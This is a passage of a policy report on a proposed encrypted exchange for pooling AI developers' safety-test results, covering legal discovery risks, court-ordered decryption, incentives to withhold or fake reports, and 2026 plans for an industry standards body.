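The Just Security article supports the bill and discloses that its writers helped develop an earlier version through the Law Reform Institute. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, Claims Journal described the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 as slim.

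### Test records as evidence

An antitrust exemption wouldn't protect developers from lawsuits over harm that their models cause. Suppose someone uses a role-play jailbreak on D's model to commit a crime, and a victim sues. D's records would show that 55 of 1,000 such attacks had succeeded in its own tests. The exchange would make this evidence more damaging, because D would have known from the published total that its rate was more than twice the pooled rate.

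The proofs could hurt D too, because a plaintiff could use the posted root of its test log to show what D knew and when.

D might respond by testing less or keeping fewer records. But a court might consider it negligent to release a model without testing it, and good records help a careful developer show what it did. D can delete records on a regular schedule, but it generally has to stop once it expects a relevant lawsuit. An exchange that relies on audits also needs members to keep their logs until the audits are over.

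Involving lawyers gives only limited protection. A company's communications with its lawyers to get legal advice are usually confidential, but the company can lose that protection by sharing them with a competitor.

US health law offers a possible solution. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports of errors to designated safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports, though they can still obtain the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect what members submit to an exchange while leaving each developer's own test logs available to courts. The pending AI bill would protect from disclosure only the notices that companies send to the Justice Department before a coordinated delay.

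### Whether a court could order decryption

A court would rarely need to decrypt D's submission, because it could order D to hand over its own unencrypted count. A regulator with the power to demand test results could do the same. Encryption mainly prevents a court or a thief from getting everyone's results from the aggregator.

Someone might still want the encrypted copy, for example if D had deleted its records or if investigators suspected that D had altered them. US federal courts can require parties to produce relevant electronic data in a usable form. Companies can't refuse by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which protects only individuals.

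The law is less clear on how much help a court can demand from a third party. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so higher courts never decided the question. The exchange's key holders would have a weaker objection than Apple, because they already have the software and a partial decryption takes a fraction of a second.

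With a 4-of-5 key, a court would need the cooperation of four of the five key holders. If two of the five were in other countries, the court might have to ask foreign courts for help. But spreading key holders across countries also exposes them to more legal systems. In Britain, for instance, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the police, usually with a judge's approval, order a person or company to decrypt data.

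Cancelling masks leave less for a court to demand, because nobody can recover an individual count from the submissions if the members routinely delete their masks after each round. The contract should specify which design the members use, who responds to legal orders, and how soon the other members must be told about an order, where the law allows this.

### Why each member may hold back

Even without legal risk, a member might prefer to receive the others' results and withhold its own. For example, an honest report might leave its author 3 points worse off, through staff time, embarrassment and lost advantage, and each of the other four members 1 point better off.

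| Other members that report | Pay-off for reporting | Pay-off for withholding | Pay-off for withholding if only contributors see the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

A member is 3 points better off if it withholds its results, whatever the others do. If all five members reason this way, nobody reports and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if they all reported.

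The last column shows the effect of reciprocity, under which only contributors receive the total. A company now gains by reporting if all four others report, breaks even if three do, and loses if fewer do. The contract should therefore take effect only once all five have signed, so that no company has to go first.

Reciprocity also rewards fake reports. If E loses no points by submitting invented figures, it gets 4 points instead of the 1 it would get for an honest report. To remove this advantage, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed 3 points. An audit of 100 records has an 88% chance of catching 20 false verdicts, so the penalty would have to be at least 3.5 points.

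Excluding E for four months would be enough, because E would lose 1 point a month. But exclusion would also hurt the honest members, whereas taking E's deposit would punish only E. With four contributors left, each would get 3 points and spend 3, so they would gain nothing until E returned and might be tempted to forgive it early.

Some members also gain less than others. If C's safeguards are so good that each report is worth only half a point to it, C gets 2 points, spends 3 and is better off staying out. The others could each pay C half a point. C would then gain 1 point and each of the others would still gain half a point.

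Encryption reduces what members lose by reporting, but it also reduces what they gain from each other's reports, because a total is less useful than a set of exploits. If a member lost 1 point by reporting instead of 3, and gained 0.5 points from each other member's report instead of 1, each member would still have a net gain of 1 point when everyone took part. The exchange would be more stable, because a member would break even with two other contributors instead of three. But if each report were worth only 0.2 points, every member would be worse off taking part.

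Economists found the same problem in cybersecurity. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) used a mathematical model to show that sharing lets firms reach the same level of security at lower cost. Without suitable incentives, though, each firm tries to benefit from the others' spending and shares nothing itself. The model also predicts that firms spend less on security when they share, which is the danger with C.

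Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable when firms' products are close substitutes, which describes leading AI models fairly well. But both papers are theoretical and neither is about AI developers, so they can't show which effect would be stronger in this exchange.

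### Plans for cooperation in 2026

In September 2026 the largest developers began publicly discussing common safety rules. Lehane said on the record that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were considering a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the US.

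The details of the planned standards body come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they first wanted federal oversight. FINRA is also a private body, but a government agency supervises it and most US brokers have to join. A voluntary body would have much less power over a company that broke its rules or refused to take part.

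*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives a fuller account of The Information's report. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided who could join or whether it would run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the body would make it harder for such competitors to help set standards.

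None of these reported functions involves pooling encrypted test results. But an exchange would need accredited auditors and common reporting rules, so the new body could make it easier to set one up.

ProMarket reports plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would share information about AI security threats across critical industries, as similar centres already do for other cyber threats.

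Security specialists consider this kind of sharing important. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts helped to rank possible areas of work for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Protecting AI systems with secure enclaves and similar hardware came fourth for importance.

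The group was small, and some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits. They disclose this conflict, and they don't list information sharing among the recommendations that match Irregular's services.

Governments could make some reporting compulsory. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a US bill that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits, but no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Such a law would weaken the incentive to withhold incidents, since every developer would have to report them. It might also make developers more cautious about sharing results voluntarily through the exchange, if those results could count as evidence of an incident they should have reported.
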